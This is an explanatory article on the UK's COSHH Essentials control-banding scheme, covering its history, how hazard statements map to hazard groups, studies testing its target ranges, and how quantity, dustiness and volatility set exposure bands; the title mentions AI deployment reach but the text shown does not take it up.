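# COSHH Essentials: how hazard groups and exposure bands combine to select chemical controls, and whether AI deployment reach could play the same part

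## What COSHH Essentials is and why it was built

COSHH Essentials is a scheme for deciding how strictly to control a chemical at work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator in Great Britain, published it in 1999 for small firms that use solvents, powders, inks or cleaning products but employ nobody who can measure what is in the air. COSHH stands for the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health, the regulations the scheme helps employers meet. A user needs the supplier's safety data sheet, a rough idea of the quantity in use, and a judgement of how readily the substance gets into the air. The result is one of four levels of control, from ordinary ventilation to getting expert help.

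### Hazard, exposure and risk

The scheme relies on the distinctions between hazard, exposure and risk, which can be illustrated with acetone, the solvent in many nail polish removers. Its hazard is its capacity to do harm, which is the same in a small bottle as in a drum. The liquid irritates the eyes and the vapour can make people drowsy. HSE's *Workplace exposure limits* defines exposure as uptake into the body by breathing, skin contact, injection or swallowing. Someone who spends a shift cleaning machine parts over an open tank may take in far more acetone than someone who wipes off nail varnish beside an open window. North West Leicestershire District Council describes risk as the likelihood of harm "in the actual circumstances of use". An employer can therefore lower the risk by switching to a less hazardous substance or by cutting exposure to the one already in use.

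An occupational exposure limit is the highest acceptable concentration of one substance in workplace air, averaged over a set period. For acetone, HSE's *EH40/2005 Workplace exposure limits*, the official British list, gives 500 parts per million (ppm) averaged over eight hours and 1,500 ppm averaged over fifteen minutes. A worker who breathed 1,000 ppm for four hours and clean air for the next four would average 500 ppm, which is the eight-hour limit. Fifteen-minute limits exist because a brief peak of some substances, such as chlorine, can do serious harm even when the eight-hour average is low.

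Occupational exposure limits began as tools for specialists. *Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemicals* (Topping, 2001) recounts that the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists published the first list in 1948, and that its introductory text warns against use by anyone without training in industrial hygiene. Britain used the American list for decades and set up its own procedure in 1984. The COSHH Regulations of 1988 then made the limits a legal matter for every employer with chemicals on the premises. Topping, an HSE official, judged that this move "has not been a success".

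Under regulation 6 of the current version, the *Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002*, an employer may not start work that is liable to expose employees to a hazardous substance without first making a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk and acting on it. Regulation 7 requires the employer to prevent exposure or, where that is not reasonably practicable, to control it adequately. The order of preference is a safer substance or process, then process design and control at the source, and only then protective equipment such as masks. Control is adequate only if the employer follows general principles of good practice and keeps exposure within any limit for the substance. For substances that may cause cancer, genetic damage or asthma, the employer must also reduce exposure to as low a level as is reasonably practicable.

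### The trouble with limits in the 1990s

All of this assumes that a limit exists and that the employer knows how to use it. In the late 1990s, neither was a safe assumption. HSE had limits for about 600 substances, while the European inventory of existing commercial chemicals listed more than 100,000. HSE was adding or revising ten to twenty limits a year, and even at twenty new limits a year, covering the rest of the inventory would have taken roughly five thousand years. The practical gap was smaller, because the 600 were generally the most widely used substances and Topping put the number of chemicals in regular use at several thousand, but most of those had no limit either. HSE now counts about 500 substances with limits, out of many thousands used at work, so most still have none.

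HSE commissioned a telephone survey to find out how firms handled the limits that did exist, and Topping, Williams and Devine (1998) report the results in *Industry's Perception and Use of Occupational Exposure Limits*. Interviewers spoke to 1,000 managers responsible for health and safety, 400 in trades with some use of chemicals and 600 in trades with daily use. Most worked in firms of ten people or fewer. Only 45% of the first group and 53% of the daily users said they understood the term "occupational exposure limit".

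To check these claims, the interviewers read ten statements about exposure limits to everyone who said they knew the term, including those who recognised it only after hearing a definition, and asked them to score how well each statement fitted from 1 to 10. One of the two dummy statements described the limit as a level at which there may be potential casualties. The first group gave it an average score of 7.6, higher than the 7.3 they gave the correct description, "as a legal limit". Topping and colleagues estimated that only 19% of the first group and 32% of the daily users really understood the term. When asked what the law required of firms that work with chemicals, 65% and 53% respectively could not name a single requirement.

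Only 16% of the managers on the contact list gave an interview, which is a weakness. But managers who knew nothing about limits had more reason to decline, so true understanding was probably even lower than the interviews showed.

Most managers did, however, report taking steps to protect their staff. About two thirds chose those steps by common sense, and those who looked for information turned mainly to their suppliers. Managers mentioned protective equipment very often and substitution hardly ever, nearly the reverse of the regulations' order of priority. Only about one in ten of the smallest firms measured the air. Topping later took the results as a sign that poor control came from a lack of knowledge, not of willingness. That is plausible, but the evidence is what managers said about themselves over the telephone, and nobody visited to see whether the controls worked.

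### From the label straight to a control

HSE could have responded by teaching small firms to set limits of their own for substances that had none. The official code of practice already recommended in-house standards. Russell, Maidment and colleagues (1998), in *An Introduction to a UK Scheme to Help Small Firms*, explain why HSE rejected the idea: firms that had never heard of the existing limits were unlikely to turn a new one into the right piece of equipment. With its advisory committee on toxic substances, HSE settled on four criteria for something better:

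- the advice should be of practical help to small and medium-sized firms;
- it should make the best use of whatever hazard information was available;
- it should be easy to use and understand;
- such firms should be able to get hold of it readily.

The second criterion shaped the design most. Suppliers already had to classify their chemicals and list the harmful properties on the safety data sheet using standard coded phrases. At the time these were R-phrases (R for risk), which hazard statements have since replaced. A scheme that started from these codes would not require users to have a toxicologist.

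The working party built a form of control banding. It sorts substances into a few classes by hazard, sorts tasks into a few classes by likely exposure, and attaches a ready-made type of control to each combination. The user goes from the label to the control without measuring anything. The original booklet, HSE's *COSHH Essentials* (1999), illustrates this with an invented firm, the Tough Lacquer Company, which moves 50 to 100 litres of a liquid called citox from drums into a heated reactor. The firm copies the hazard codes and boiling point from the data sheet, ticks boxes for the hazard, the amount and the volatility, and reads off "containment" from a table. An index then leads it to two illustrated guidance sheets, one on emptying drums and one on mixing, and it eventually buys a drum pump.

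This procedure still relies on exposure limits, although the user does not see them. Russell and colleagues argue by analogy that a substance without a limit should need roughly the same control as substances of similar hazard that have one. HSE's designers therefore used recently reviewed, health-based limits to check the concentrations that the scheme treats as acceptable. HSE explains the controls by how far exposure could exceed such a benchmark, with far better performance needed where people could be exposed to 100 times the benchmark than where they could be exposed to twice it. So the controls for many thousands of substances without good limits depend on the few hundred substances that have them, and the scheme can be no sounder than those limits and the analogy from them. The scheme also depends on the supplier, because a wrong code on the data sheet leads to the wrong control.

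Several industries, including pharmaceuticals, had drawn up their own banding schemes earlier in the decade, and some of their developers sat on HSE's working party. Russell and colleagues claim only that a general scheme aimed at small firms and accompanied by control advice was new. They also acknowledge that employers would ignore a scheme that demanded too much and suppliers would not recommend it, but that workers would fall ill if it demanded too little. The working party chose to err on the side of caution.

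### From booklet to web tool and back to paper

In August 1998 the *Annals of Occupational Hygiene* published the survey, the introduction by Russell and colleagues, and two technical papers, Brooke's on toxicology and Maidment's on exposure and control. HSE published the scheme in May 1999 as a loose-leaf pack (reference HSG193). The pack contained the booklet, sixty guidance sheets with an index, and two leaflets on the law.

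A free web version using the same method followed on 30 April 2002. Topping (2002) reported early figures of 18,430 unique visitors and 25,557 completed assessments. He also reported a telephone survey of 500 buyers of the paper pack, in which 80% had used it, 75% had taken action and only 5% had found it fairly difficult. These are good results for a government publication, but people who pay for a guide to chemical control are unlikely to be the managers who could not name a single legal duty. The share who had taken action also does not show whether workers breathed cleaner air.

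European law on classification and labelling then replaced R-phrases with hazard statements, or H-statements. In January 2017 HSE issued a technical guide updated for the new codes, *COSHH essentials: Controlling exposure to chemicals*. The guide sets out the rules, tables and default values behind the tool and marks the 1999 booklet as withdrawn. It is intended for occupational hygienists, the specialists the original users did not have.

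HSE then closed the web tool on 31 January 2025. Its notice, *COSHH e-tool*, told users to finish their assessments before that date and gave no reason for the closure. In 2026 the scheme consists mostly of documents. HSE's *COSHH essentials* page lists advice sheets for particular trades and materials, including baking, printing, welding and silica dust. On its main COSHH page, HSE now describes COSHH Essentials simply as control guidance sheets for hazardous processes and tasks. The technical guide is still on HSE's list of *COSHH Essentials guidance publications*, which dates from December 2024.

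The name has thus come to refer to the sheets rather than the banding method. A baker or a welder may lose little by this, since the trade sheets directly cover their tasks. A small firm with an unusual chemical and no sheet for its trade is worse off, because the web tool used to guide it through choosing controls, and the surviving account of the method is not written for such firms.

### Legal standing and scope

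COSHH Essentials is voluntary guidance. HSE's standard wording is that an employer who follows it "will normally be doing enough to comply with the law", which is not a guarantee. Russell and colleagues state that using the scheme does not in itself amount to the suitable and sufficient assessment that the regulations demand, and HSE repeats the point in its *Frequently asked questions*, last updated in August 2025. The employer still has to check that the advice fits the actual task and consider matters the banding method does not cover, such as health checks and air monitoring. Exposure limits, where they exist, remain binding.

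In August 1999, HSE instructed its inspectors, in a document also titled *COSHH essentials*, to recommend the pack strongly to small firms in difficulty. If inspectors found poor control at a firm that had followed the pack, they should still consider enforcement, but take account of the effort already made.

The scheme's scope is limited largely because it starts from the supplier's hazard codes. Wood dust from a saw or fume from a weld comes with no label, so the method cannot assign it to a hazard group, although HSE covers some of these hazards in its trade sheets. Pesticides and veterinary medicines are excluded because they fell outside the labelling rules the scheme was built on, and lead and asbestos because they have their own regulations. The method also excludes gases, and liquids above their boiling point, because it is based on how readily a solid or liquid gets into the air,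 and a gas is already there.

COSHH Essentials also omits fire and environmental damage, but unlike its other omissions, these hazards have codes on the data sheet, which the user has to set aside. Acetone is highly flammable, so a firm that chose its controls for acetone by the health codes alone could have good ventilation and an unsafe electric pump. The 1999 booklet therefore tells users to check the data sheet again for these hazards before they buy anything. Fire and environmental risks sometimes require stricter controls than health risks do.

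The user starts with the substance's hazard statements, which place it in one of five hazard groups, A to E. For groups A to D, the scheme sets a target range for the concentration in air. The amount in use, combined with the dustiness of a solid or the volatility of a liquid, places the task in one of four exposure predictor bands. Each band has an assumed concentration under general ventilation, under engineering control such as local extraction, and under containment. The user chooses the least strict of these controls that brings the concentration within or below the target range. If none of them does, or if the substance is in group E, the user seeks expert advice.

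## How hazard statements place a substance in a hazard group

Each hazard statement has a code whose first digit gives the type of hazard. Codes in the H200s cover physical dangers such as explosion, the H300s cover health, and the H400s cover the environment. HSE uses only the health codes and three supplementary European statements with the prefix EUH. In its 2017 technical guide, HSE sorts 32 statements into the five hazard groups. Groups A to D each have a target range for dust, in milligrams per cubic metre of air (mg/m³), and another for vapour, in ppm.

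| Group | Dust (mg/m³) | Vapour (ppm) | Hazard statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 | 50 to 500 | H304 can kill if swallowed and drawn into the airways; H315 irritates skin; H319 seriously irritates eyes; H336 drowsiness or dizziness; EUH066 dry or cracked skin after repeated exposure |
| B | 0.1 to 1 | 5 to 50 | H302 harmful if swallowed; H312 harmful on skin; H332 harmful if inhaled; H371 may damage organs |
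| C | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 5 | H301 toxic if swallowed; H311 toxic on skin; H331 toxic if inhaled; H314 severe burns; H317 skin allergy; H318 serious eye damage; H335 may irritate the airways; H370 damages organs; H373 may damage organs after long or repeated exposure; EUH071 corrosive to the airways |
| D | below 0.01 | below 0.5 | H300 fatal when swallowed; H310 fatal on skin; H330 fatal when breathed in; H351 suspected carcinogen; H360 can harm fertility or an unborn baby; H361 suspected of the same harm; H362 may harm breast-fed children; H372 damages organs after long or repeated exposure |
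| E | none | none | H334 allergy or asthma when breathed in; H340 can damage genes; H341 suspected of damaging genes; H350 known or presumed carcinogen; EUH070 toxic by eye contact |

Acetone's health hazard codes are H319, H336 and EUH066. All three belong to group A, so 50 to 500 ppm is adequate control under the scheme. Acetone's eight-hour legal limit is at the top of that range.

Many substances have codes from more than one group. Such a substance is placed in the highest of those groups, as Scheffers, Doornaert and colleagues explain in *On the Strength and Validity of Hazard Banding* (2016). Baker gives an example in *COSHH Risk Assessment Procedure* (2016), a guide for staff of the Science and Technology Facilities Council, a British research body. A laboratory cleans equipment with trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent. Its codes, in the older R-phrase form, include cancer and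 possible irreversible effects, which belong to group E, and irritation and drowsiness, which belong to group A. Baker puts it in group E, and the milder codes don't change that. The number of codes doesn't matter either, so a substance whose highest group is C gets the same target range whether it has one group C code or six.

### Tenfold steps

HSE grouped together hazards that it judged to require control to similar concentrations in air. The groups therefore rank substances by how low their concentration in air must be kept, rather than by how serious the harm is.

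The upper limit of group A is 500 ppm for vapours and 10 mg/m³ for dusts. HSE thinks that, under good practice, exposure to any substance should stay within these limits except for occasional peaks. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, had capped its own banding scheme in 1997 on similar grounds. *History and Evolution of Control Banding* (Zalk and Nelson, 2008) reports that the association followed good hygiene practice and the 10 mg/m³ maximum for dust in the COSHH regulations.

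Both ends of the range fall tenfold with each step from group A to group C. A range this wide suits the evidence, because a hazard code gives only a type of harm and sometimes a broad bracket of doses. It also suits the controls, because HSE expects each step up in control to cut exposure about tenfold. Group D has an upper limit but no lower one, so it can include both a substance that does harm at 0.01 ppm and another that does harm only at 5 ppm. The user can't tell from the group that the first needs far cleaner air.

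The dust column is in mg/m³, which measures mass, while the vapour column is in parts per million, which measures the proportion of molecules. For a vapour with a molecular weight of 100, 500 ppm is about 2,000 mg/m³, roughly 200 times the dust ceiling for the same group. The scheme is therefore far more lenient, by weight, with vapours than with dusts.

### Skin, eyes and group S

Extraction and ventilation do little to protect a worker from a splash on the hand, so HSE has a sixth group, S, which it adds to the letter from A to E. Group S covers substances that cause irritation, burns or allergy through direct contact, and those that pass through the skin and cause harm inside the body. In the trichloroethylene example, Baker's full entry is "E & S".

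Group S has no target range for concentration in air because it covers harm through skin or eye contact. It leads to advice sheets on gloves, other protective equipment and ways to avoid contact. HSE's *Harm via skin or eye contact COSHH Essentials* offers these sheets for use alongside any of the four control approaches.

HSE's 2017 guide describes the kinds of harm that belong in S but does not mark which H-statements fall into it. Baker reports that the triggers under the old codes included harm by skin contact, burns, skin irritation, serious eye damage and skin allergy. But Baker treats every health code as a skin risk, reasoning that most products can irritate or penetrate the skin. That is a safe rule for a laboratory, but if every substance with a health code is in S, the label no longer helps identify those that need the most care.

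Skin codes also count towards the main group. H314, for severe burns, puts a substance in group C, which also means stricter control of airborne exposure. Codes for swallowing count too, so H301, "Toxic if swallowed", gives the same target range as H331, "Toxic if inhaled". This lets the scheme use whatever toxicity data exist, as its designers wanted, but it assumes that a substance's toxicity when swallowed is a fair guide to its toxicity when inhaled.

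### Why group E has no target range

For most poisons, toxicologists can look for a dose low enough to do no noticeable harm and set a limit below it. HSE holds that they cannot yet do this with confidence for genetic damage, the cancers that arise from it, or respiratory sensitisation, an allergy of the airways that can cause asthma. One damaged cell may in principle be enough to start a tumour, and a person with sensitised airways may react to traces of the substance. HSE therefore sets no exposure range for group E and refers users to a specialist whatever amount they use.

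By contrast, Scheffers and colleagues report that the chemical manufacturer Solvay sets a range for the top group in its in-house scheme, 0.005 to 0.05 ppm for vapours and 0.001 to 0.01 mg/m³ for dusts. A plant engineer can design controls to meet that range, but a small firm without a specialist could easily mistake it for a safe level, which HSE says nobody can identify.

HSE's reasons do not explain every code in the group. HSE does not say why it included EUH070, "Toxic by eye contact", which has no obvious connection with genes or asthma.

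### Different harms in the same group

The H-statements follow the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System (GHS) for classifying and labelling chemicals. Some GHS classes depend on a dose. Jones and Nicas give the doses for inhalation in *Margins of Safety Provided by COSHH Essentials* (2006). Sudden poisoning by a vapour is measured by the concentration that kills half of a group of rats in four hours. A concentration of 10 to 20 milligrams per litre of air puts the vapour in group B, 2 to 10 in group C, and anything under 2 in group D. Long-term organ damage is measured by the lowest concentration that significantly harms rats exposed for six hours a day over 90 days. A concentration of 0.2 to 1 milligram per litre puts the substance in group C, and anything lower in group D.

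Group C therefore includes both a vapour that kills rats at 5 milligrams per litre and one that slowly damages their organs at a tenth of that concentration. It also includes substances that cause burns, skin allergy, or airway irritation that may pass within hours. HSE judges that keeping these substances at similar concentrations in the air protects workers from all of these effects.

Most health hazard codes are not based on a dose. A substance gets H350 because there is good evidence that it can cause cancer, however strong or weak a carcinogen it is, and codes for harm to fertility work the same way. The hazard group is therefore a default for the type of harm. Under the old codes, Baker notes, experts could use evidence on a particular substance to move an airway irritant or a reproductive toxin down one group. A small firm would hardly be able to do that.

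Some placements are surprising. H304 is in group A although it contains the word "fatal". It covers liquids that can enter the lungs when someone swallows them or vomits, which cleaner air would not prevent. H335, for airway irritation, is in group C beside "Toxic if inhaled". Airborne substances do cause this irritation, but experts differ widely on how much control it needs. Scheffers and colleagues compared the British scheme with Solvay's and two public German ones, and found H335 in group C in the British and Solvay schemes, in A in one German scheme and in B in the other.

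The treatment of suspected hazards is harder to defend. A substance suspected of causing genetic defects (H341) goes into group E, which always requires a specialist. A substance suspected of causing cancer (H351) goes into group D, where ordinary engineering control can be enough if the amount is small. HSE puts all proven carcinogens in group E, though some may cause cancer without damaging genes. This weakens the argument that suspected carcinogens belong in a lower group because they may not cause the genetic damage that rules out a safe level. For harm to fertility or the unborn child, HSE puts both proven and suspected cases in group D.

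The split between H341 and H351 is older than the H-statements. Baker's table of R-phrases puts "Limited evidence of a carcinogenic effect" in D and "Possible risk of irreversible effects", the phrase for suspected genetic damage, in E. HSE seems simply to have carried the old groups over. H341 and H351 share a band in each of the other three schemes that Scheffers and colleagues examined.

*A control banding method for chemical risk assessment in occupational settings*, which describes a French scheme, says there is no agreed method for settling such cases and attributes the differences between schemes to expert judgement. The French designers reserved their top band for substances that can kill outright, while HSE puts these in group D. Scheffers and colleagues compared four schemes across 229 substances and found that any two schemes agreed on the band for between 24% and 65% of them.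 The British scheme put 39% of the substances in its top two groups, against 61% for the strictest scheme and 24% for the most lenient.

### Mixtures

A mixture that a firm buys comes with its own codes, but for mixtures the firm makes itself, HSE works from the ingredients. Any ingredient in group E puts the whole mixture in E, and any ingredient in S adds S. An ingredient in group D or C decides the group once it makes up 0.05% of the mixture, and an ingredient in group B once it makes up 10%. Every other mixture is in group A. HSE makes an exception for H334, the asthma code, at 0.1% or more but less than 0.5%, if nothing else in the mixture would put it in C or D. In that case, the user takes the control from a separate table, which for kilogram or litre quantities never goes beyond engineering control. This is hard to reconcile with the rule for group E, since H334 is a group E code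 and would therefore call for a specialist at any concentration.

### Comparison with exposure limits

The target ranges are based on an analogy with existing exposure limits. Brooke, the HSE toxicologist who described this part of the scheme in 1998, tested that analogy on 111 substances with health-based British limits. Jones and Nicas report that the limit was below the target range for only two of them.

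This score is good, but the test was fairly easy, because Brooke counted a failure only where the limit was below the bottom of the range. Suppose a solvent in group A, where the range is 50 to 500 ppm, has a limit of 60 ppm. It passes because 60 is above 50. Yet a workshop with 400 ppm in the air would also be within the range, at nearly seven times the limit. The employer would still have to meet the limit, but an employer using a similar substance with no limit would have only the range to go by.

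A wider comparison in 2017 covered 850 substances with limits from nine bodies worldwide and again found the ranges valid. It also used a few derived no-effect levels, which companies calculate themselves when they register a substance under European law. The larger sample makes it much less likely that Brooke's result came from a lucky choice of substances, and the comparison covers the period after H-statements replaced R-phrases.

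Scheffers and colleagues got a less favourable result with their 229 substances (158 vapours or gases and 71 dusts or aerosols). They took the lowest health-based value they could find for each substance and compared the spread of these values in each hazard group with the target range. The values for dusts fitted HSE's ranges well. For vapours, 62% of the values in group A, 25% in group B and 19% in group C were below the bottom of the range. A firm that kept its air anywhere within the group A target range would therefore have exceeded the recommended level for about six in ten of that group's vapours.

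They also examined how well the groups separate strong poisons from weak ones, which depends on substances with similar limits being grouped together. In the British scheme, the limits within one group typically spread over a factor of 100 for dusts and 1,000 for vapours, while the target range allows for a factor of ten. Hazard group explained 25% of the variation in vapour limits (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 36% to 41% in the other three schemes. The average vapour limit differed clearly within only one of the four pairs of neighbouring groups. For dusts, the British scheme explained 41% of the variation, about as much as the other schemes.

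Four of the six authors worked for Solvay, which also paid for the data processing, and Solvay's own scheme scored highest for vapours and tied for highest for dusts. Solvay's involvement is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it matters less for how HSE's ranges compare with published limits. The choice of limits probably matters more. About 60% of the values were derived no-effect levels, of which the 2017 comparison used only a few, and taking the lowest available value makes any range look more lenient. The sample also had few low-hazard substances, so the 62% figure for group A is the least certain of the three. Even so, the choice of limits alone does not easily explain the difference between dusts and vapours, which also appears when the ranges are compared with animal data.

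### Comparison with harmful doses

Jones and Nicas, of the University of California, Berkeley, objected to using exposure limits to judge the scheme because limits have never depended on health alone. They cite a 1990 study by Roach and Rappaport, which found that the 1976 American limits matched existing workplace levels more closely than they matched harmless levels. Jones and Nicas argue that even limits described as health-based reflect what industry can afford and achieve. If so, a scheme that reproduces the limits may only reproduce current practice.

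They proposed comparing the target range directly with the dose that harmed animals. They convert the animal dose to an average over an eight-hour working day and divide it by the top of the target range to get the margin of safety. Take a vapour with a molecular weight of 60 that is just mild enough for group A, so that 20 milligrams per litre kills half the rats in four hours. Over eight hours that averages 10 milligrams per litre. The top of the range, 500 ppm, is about 1.2 milligrams per litre, so the margin is roughly 8.

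This is the worst case for group A, and most substances in the group are much less poisonous. For vapours under the R-phrase version of the scheme, Jones and Nicas found worst-case margins below 10 in groups A and B, and between 5 and 25 for sudden poisoning in group C. For long-term organ damage in group C, the margin fell below 1 for molecular weights above 100, which means that under the scheme, workers could be exposed to a higher concentration than the one that had injured rats. Brooke had already acknowledged that this could happen.

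For dusts, the worst-case margins in groups A to C ran from 190 to 1,250. The difference between dusts and vapours comes largely from the units. The animal doses that define the classes are broadly similar by weight for both, but the vapour ranges allow far more material by weight, and the amount rises with molecular weight.

The lowest of these figures no longer describe the British scheme. Jones and Nicas also examined an International Labour Organization version, which had the same target ranges but used the GHS classes. It put those classes in the same groups as the corresponding H-statements in HSE's present table. The GHS dose brackets are stricter, and the worst-case vapour margins rise to between 10 and 50 in group B and between 20 and 100 for sudden poisoning in group C. For long-term organ damage in group C, the same arithmetic gives a margin of about 3 for the heaviest molecules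 Jones and Nicas considered. In group A the margins stay below 10.

Whether such margins are too small depends on what they are compared with. Jones and Nicas point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency would divide the lowest harmful dose from a 90-day animal study by 10,000 to protect the general public. That standard has to cover infants, the sick and people exposed day and night for life, so it may not suit a workplace. Jones and Nicas also say that margins like those of COSHH Essentials were typical of British occupational limits in the early 1990s. Their criticism therefore applies to occupational limits as much as to the scheme, and they expect the difference in margins to matter more as the workforce comes to resemble the general population.

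The worst case is less likely for a well-studied substance. If the substance damages organs at low doses, it should also have the code for that, and the scheme uses the stricter group. Human evidence can also lead to a stricter classification than the rat data alone. Neither safeguard helps with a substance whose only test is a single lethal-dose study.

Small margins leave little room for controls to perform worse than expected, as controls often did in the workplace measurements that Jones and Nicas cite. They therefore wanted users to see the target ranges, which the booklet did not give, so that firms that measured their air could tell whether their controls were working. HSE's 2017 guide for specialists includes the ranges.

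### Do the codes rank substances correctly?

Even if the ranges are too high or too low, the scheme could still put substances in the right order. Luo and Yeh provide evidence on this in *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses and high-throughput screening* (2025). They sorted substances into five equal bands by the estimated daily dose at which 1% of people would show an effect, using the cautious end of each estimate. They then compared the bands with the hazard statements of 2,719 substances. If a hazard statement were unrelated to potency, about 20% of the substances that carry it would fall in the most potent band.

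| Route | "Fatal" (group D) | "Toxic" (group C) | "Harmful" (group B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowed | 78.3% | 49.7% | 27.2% |
| On skin | 69.0% | 47.3% | 33.7% |
| Inhaled | 54.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

The percentages are the shares of substances in the most potent fifth, and they fall in the order expected from HSE's groups. The results for group A also fit this grouping well. Of the substances with H304, 19.5% were in the most potent fifth, about the share expected by chance. Of those with H336, the code for drowsiness, 5.8% were in the most potent fifth and 36.2% in the least potent.

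The codes for eye damage (H318) and eye irritation (H319) showed no relation to potency, although HSE puts H318 in group C and H319 in group A. A swallowed dose is a poor measure of what a splash does to the eye, so this is little evidence against the grouping. But it does suggest that H318 alone is weak evidence that a substance needs air a hundred times cleaner than a substance with H319 needs.

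Luo and Yeh also found that substances with more hazard statements tended to be more potent. About half of those with seven to nine statements were in the most potent fifth. COSHH Essentials does not use the number of statements, because only the highest group counts. Counting them could also mislead, since a thoroughly tested substance may have more statements than a dangerous one that nobody has examined.

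The study's main weakness as a test of a scheme for controlling airborne exposure is that it uses oral doses. Luo and Yeh note that oral reference doses correlate only weakly with the equivalent inhalation figures (a coefficient of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Errors in the estimates may explain some of that weakness, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that substances labelled "Toxic if swallowed" and "Toxic if inhaled" should have the same target concentration in air.

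### Dependence on classification

Zalk and Nelson wrote in 2008 that the accuracy of the toxicological ratings was "in question" and called for a re-evaluation. The 2017 comparison provides part of that re-evaluation. But a hazard group can only reflect the classification it is based on, and classifications change for reasons other than new evidence about a substance.

The move from R-phrases to H-statements could change a substance's hazard group without any new evidence about the substance. Under the old rules, a vapour that kills half the exposed rats at 5 milligrams per litre counted as harmful and belonged in group B. The GHS brackets classify it as toxic, which puts it in group C and lowers its target range from 5 to 50 ppm to 0.5 to 5 ppm.

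Missing evidence can put a substance in too low a hazard group. A substance gets no cancer code if nobody has looked for cancer, and under the highest-group rule a missing code can only lower the group or leave it unchanged. Scheffers and colleagues advise users to check how good the classification is before they rely on the band, which a toxicologist at Solvay can do more easily than the owner of a small printing firm.

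Great Britain and the European Union have also begun to classify substances differently. The EU has added hazard classes that are not in the GHS, including one for endocrine disruptors, which are substances that interfere with hormones. Suppliers in the EU must label these with new statements, EUH380 for known or presumed effects on people and EUH381 for suspected ones. Great Britain's own classification regulation does not include the new classes. HSE (2025) consulted on changes to the British rules in summer 2025 and published its response in February 2026.

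The position was unchanged that autumn. In a written answer of 26 October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Chemicals*, 2026), the minister Sir Stephen Timms said that HSE considers all relevant mandatory EU classifications except those in hazard classes that the EU has adopted outside the GHS and that the British regulation lacks. HSE publishes technical reports on individual substances that give its reasons for any divergence.

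HSE's table therefore does not include EUH380 or EUH381. Some endocrine disruptors still fall in group D because they also damage fertility or the unborn child and carry H360 or H361. For the others, a British user who finds the new code on a European data sheet cannot look up a group. Older versions of the table, such as the one in Baker's guide, put every H-number "not otherwise listed" in group A. Anyone who applied that rule to EUH380 would place a known endocrine disruptor among the least hazardous substances in the scheme.

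## How quantity, dustiness and volatility set the exposure predictor band

The hazard group determines how clean the air has to be. HSE estimates, rather than measures, how much of the substance the task would put into the air, based on the amount in use and the dustiness of a solid or the volatility of a liquid. Each of these two factors has three levels, and together they give an exposure predictor band, from EP1 for tasks likely to put the least into the air to EP4 for those likely to put the most.

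Many other things affect exposure, but the technical paper behind this part of the scheme, Maidment's *Occupational Hygiene Considerations in the Development of a Structured Approach* (1998), presents a deliberately simple model. Zalk and Nelson report that Maidment, who worked at HSE, stressed keeping the number of factors small because each extra level makes the tool harder for the manager of a small firm to use. Two factors with three levels each give nine combinations, while a third such factor would make 27 and a fourth 81. Russell and colleagues explain that the factors also had to rest on information that firms could easily get.

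### Amount per task

A small amount means grams or millilitres, a medium amount kilograms or litres, and a large amount tonnes or cubic metres. Under HSE's 1999 booklet, users judge the amount per operation or batch, so stock in the storeroom does not count. In one of its two examples, the Tough Lacquer Company uses 50 to 100 litres of citox per batch, which is a medium amount. In the other, a printing firm called Glocolor buys a pigment, colbium, in 20-kilogram kegs and weighs it into 2-kilogram bags. The amount is medium whether the firm goes by the keg or the bag.

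These levels are so wide that a firm that pours 2 litres of solvent and one that pours 800 litres both use a medium amount. A manager whose guess is wrong by a factor of three will therefore usually still choose the right level. HSE does not define exactly where grams end and kilograms begin, and it tells users to choose the larger level if in doubt.

Counting by the batch also means that repeating a task doesn't change its band. Weighing out one bag of pigment a day gets the same band as weighing out bags all shift, although the second task exposes the worker to dust for far longer.

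### Dustiness by eye

For solids, the booklet gives three descriptions, and the user picks the one that fits.

| Dustiness | Form of the solid | What happens in use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Pellets that do not break up | Little visible dust | PVC pellets, waxed flakes |
| Medium | Crystals or granules | Visible dust that soon settles and stays on surfaces | Soap powder |
| High | Fine, light powder | Dust clouds that hang in the air for several minutes | Cement, carbon black, chalk dust |

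The safety data sheet may not help in judging dustiness. Glocolor's safety manager knows from experience, and from talking to the union safety representative, that clouds form when staff weigh colbium, so the manager rates its dustiness as high. The manager considers a less dusty form, but the pigment has to be a fine powder to disperse in the ink.

Dustiness is probably the least reliable of the inputs, and HSE's 2017 guide calls its assessment subjective. Zalk and Nelson describe a German study in which Tischer and colleagues compared the scheme with workplace measurements. They thought that the amount in use was easy to establish and that the volatility of a pure liquid carried little uncertainty, but that dustiness needed more attention. The finest particles, which travel deepest into the lungs, are also the hardest to see, so a solid can look less dusty than it is.

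### Volatility and temperature

A liquid evaporates faster when it is warm, so HSE compares its boiling point with the temperature of the task. At room temperature, volatility is high if the boiling point is 50 °C or lower, medium between 50 °C and 150 °C, and low above 150 °C. For a heated or cooled process at temperature PT, in degrees Celsius, HSE's 2017 guide gives a general rule:

- volatility is high if the boiling point is at most 2 × PT + 10;
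- volatility is low if the boiling point is at least 5 × PT + 50;
- volatility is medium in between.

The Tough Lacquer Company's reactor runs at 50 °C, and at that temperature the rule puts the borders of medium volatility at boiling points of 110 °C and 300 °C. Citox boils at 134 °C, so it has medium volatility. Users of the booklet read the same result from a chart with two sloping lines. If the process temperature varies, the user uses the highest value. A substance that boils below 20 °C is a gas at room temperature and falls outside the scheme.

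At 20 °C the rule gives the room-temperature borders of 50 °C and 150 °C. But HSE's guide takes room temperature to be 25 °C, where the rule gives 60 °C and 175 °C. Acetone, which boils at 56 °C, therefore has medium volatility by the room-temperature borders but high volatility by the rule at 25 °C.

Boiling point is a stand-in for vapour pressure, the pressure that a liquid's vapour reaches in a closed container. The higher the vapour pressure, the more vapour the air above the liquid can hold. *A Chemical Risk Ranking and Scoring Method for the Selection of Harmful Substances* reports a correlation of −0.95 between the logarithms of boiling point and vapour pressure, so its ranking uses boiling point alone. HSE's guide also defines the volatility levels directly by vapour pressure: low is below 500 pascals (Pa), medium is 500 to 25,000 Pa, and high is above 25,000 Pa.

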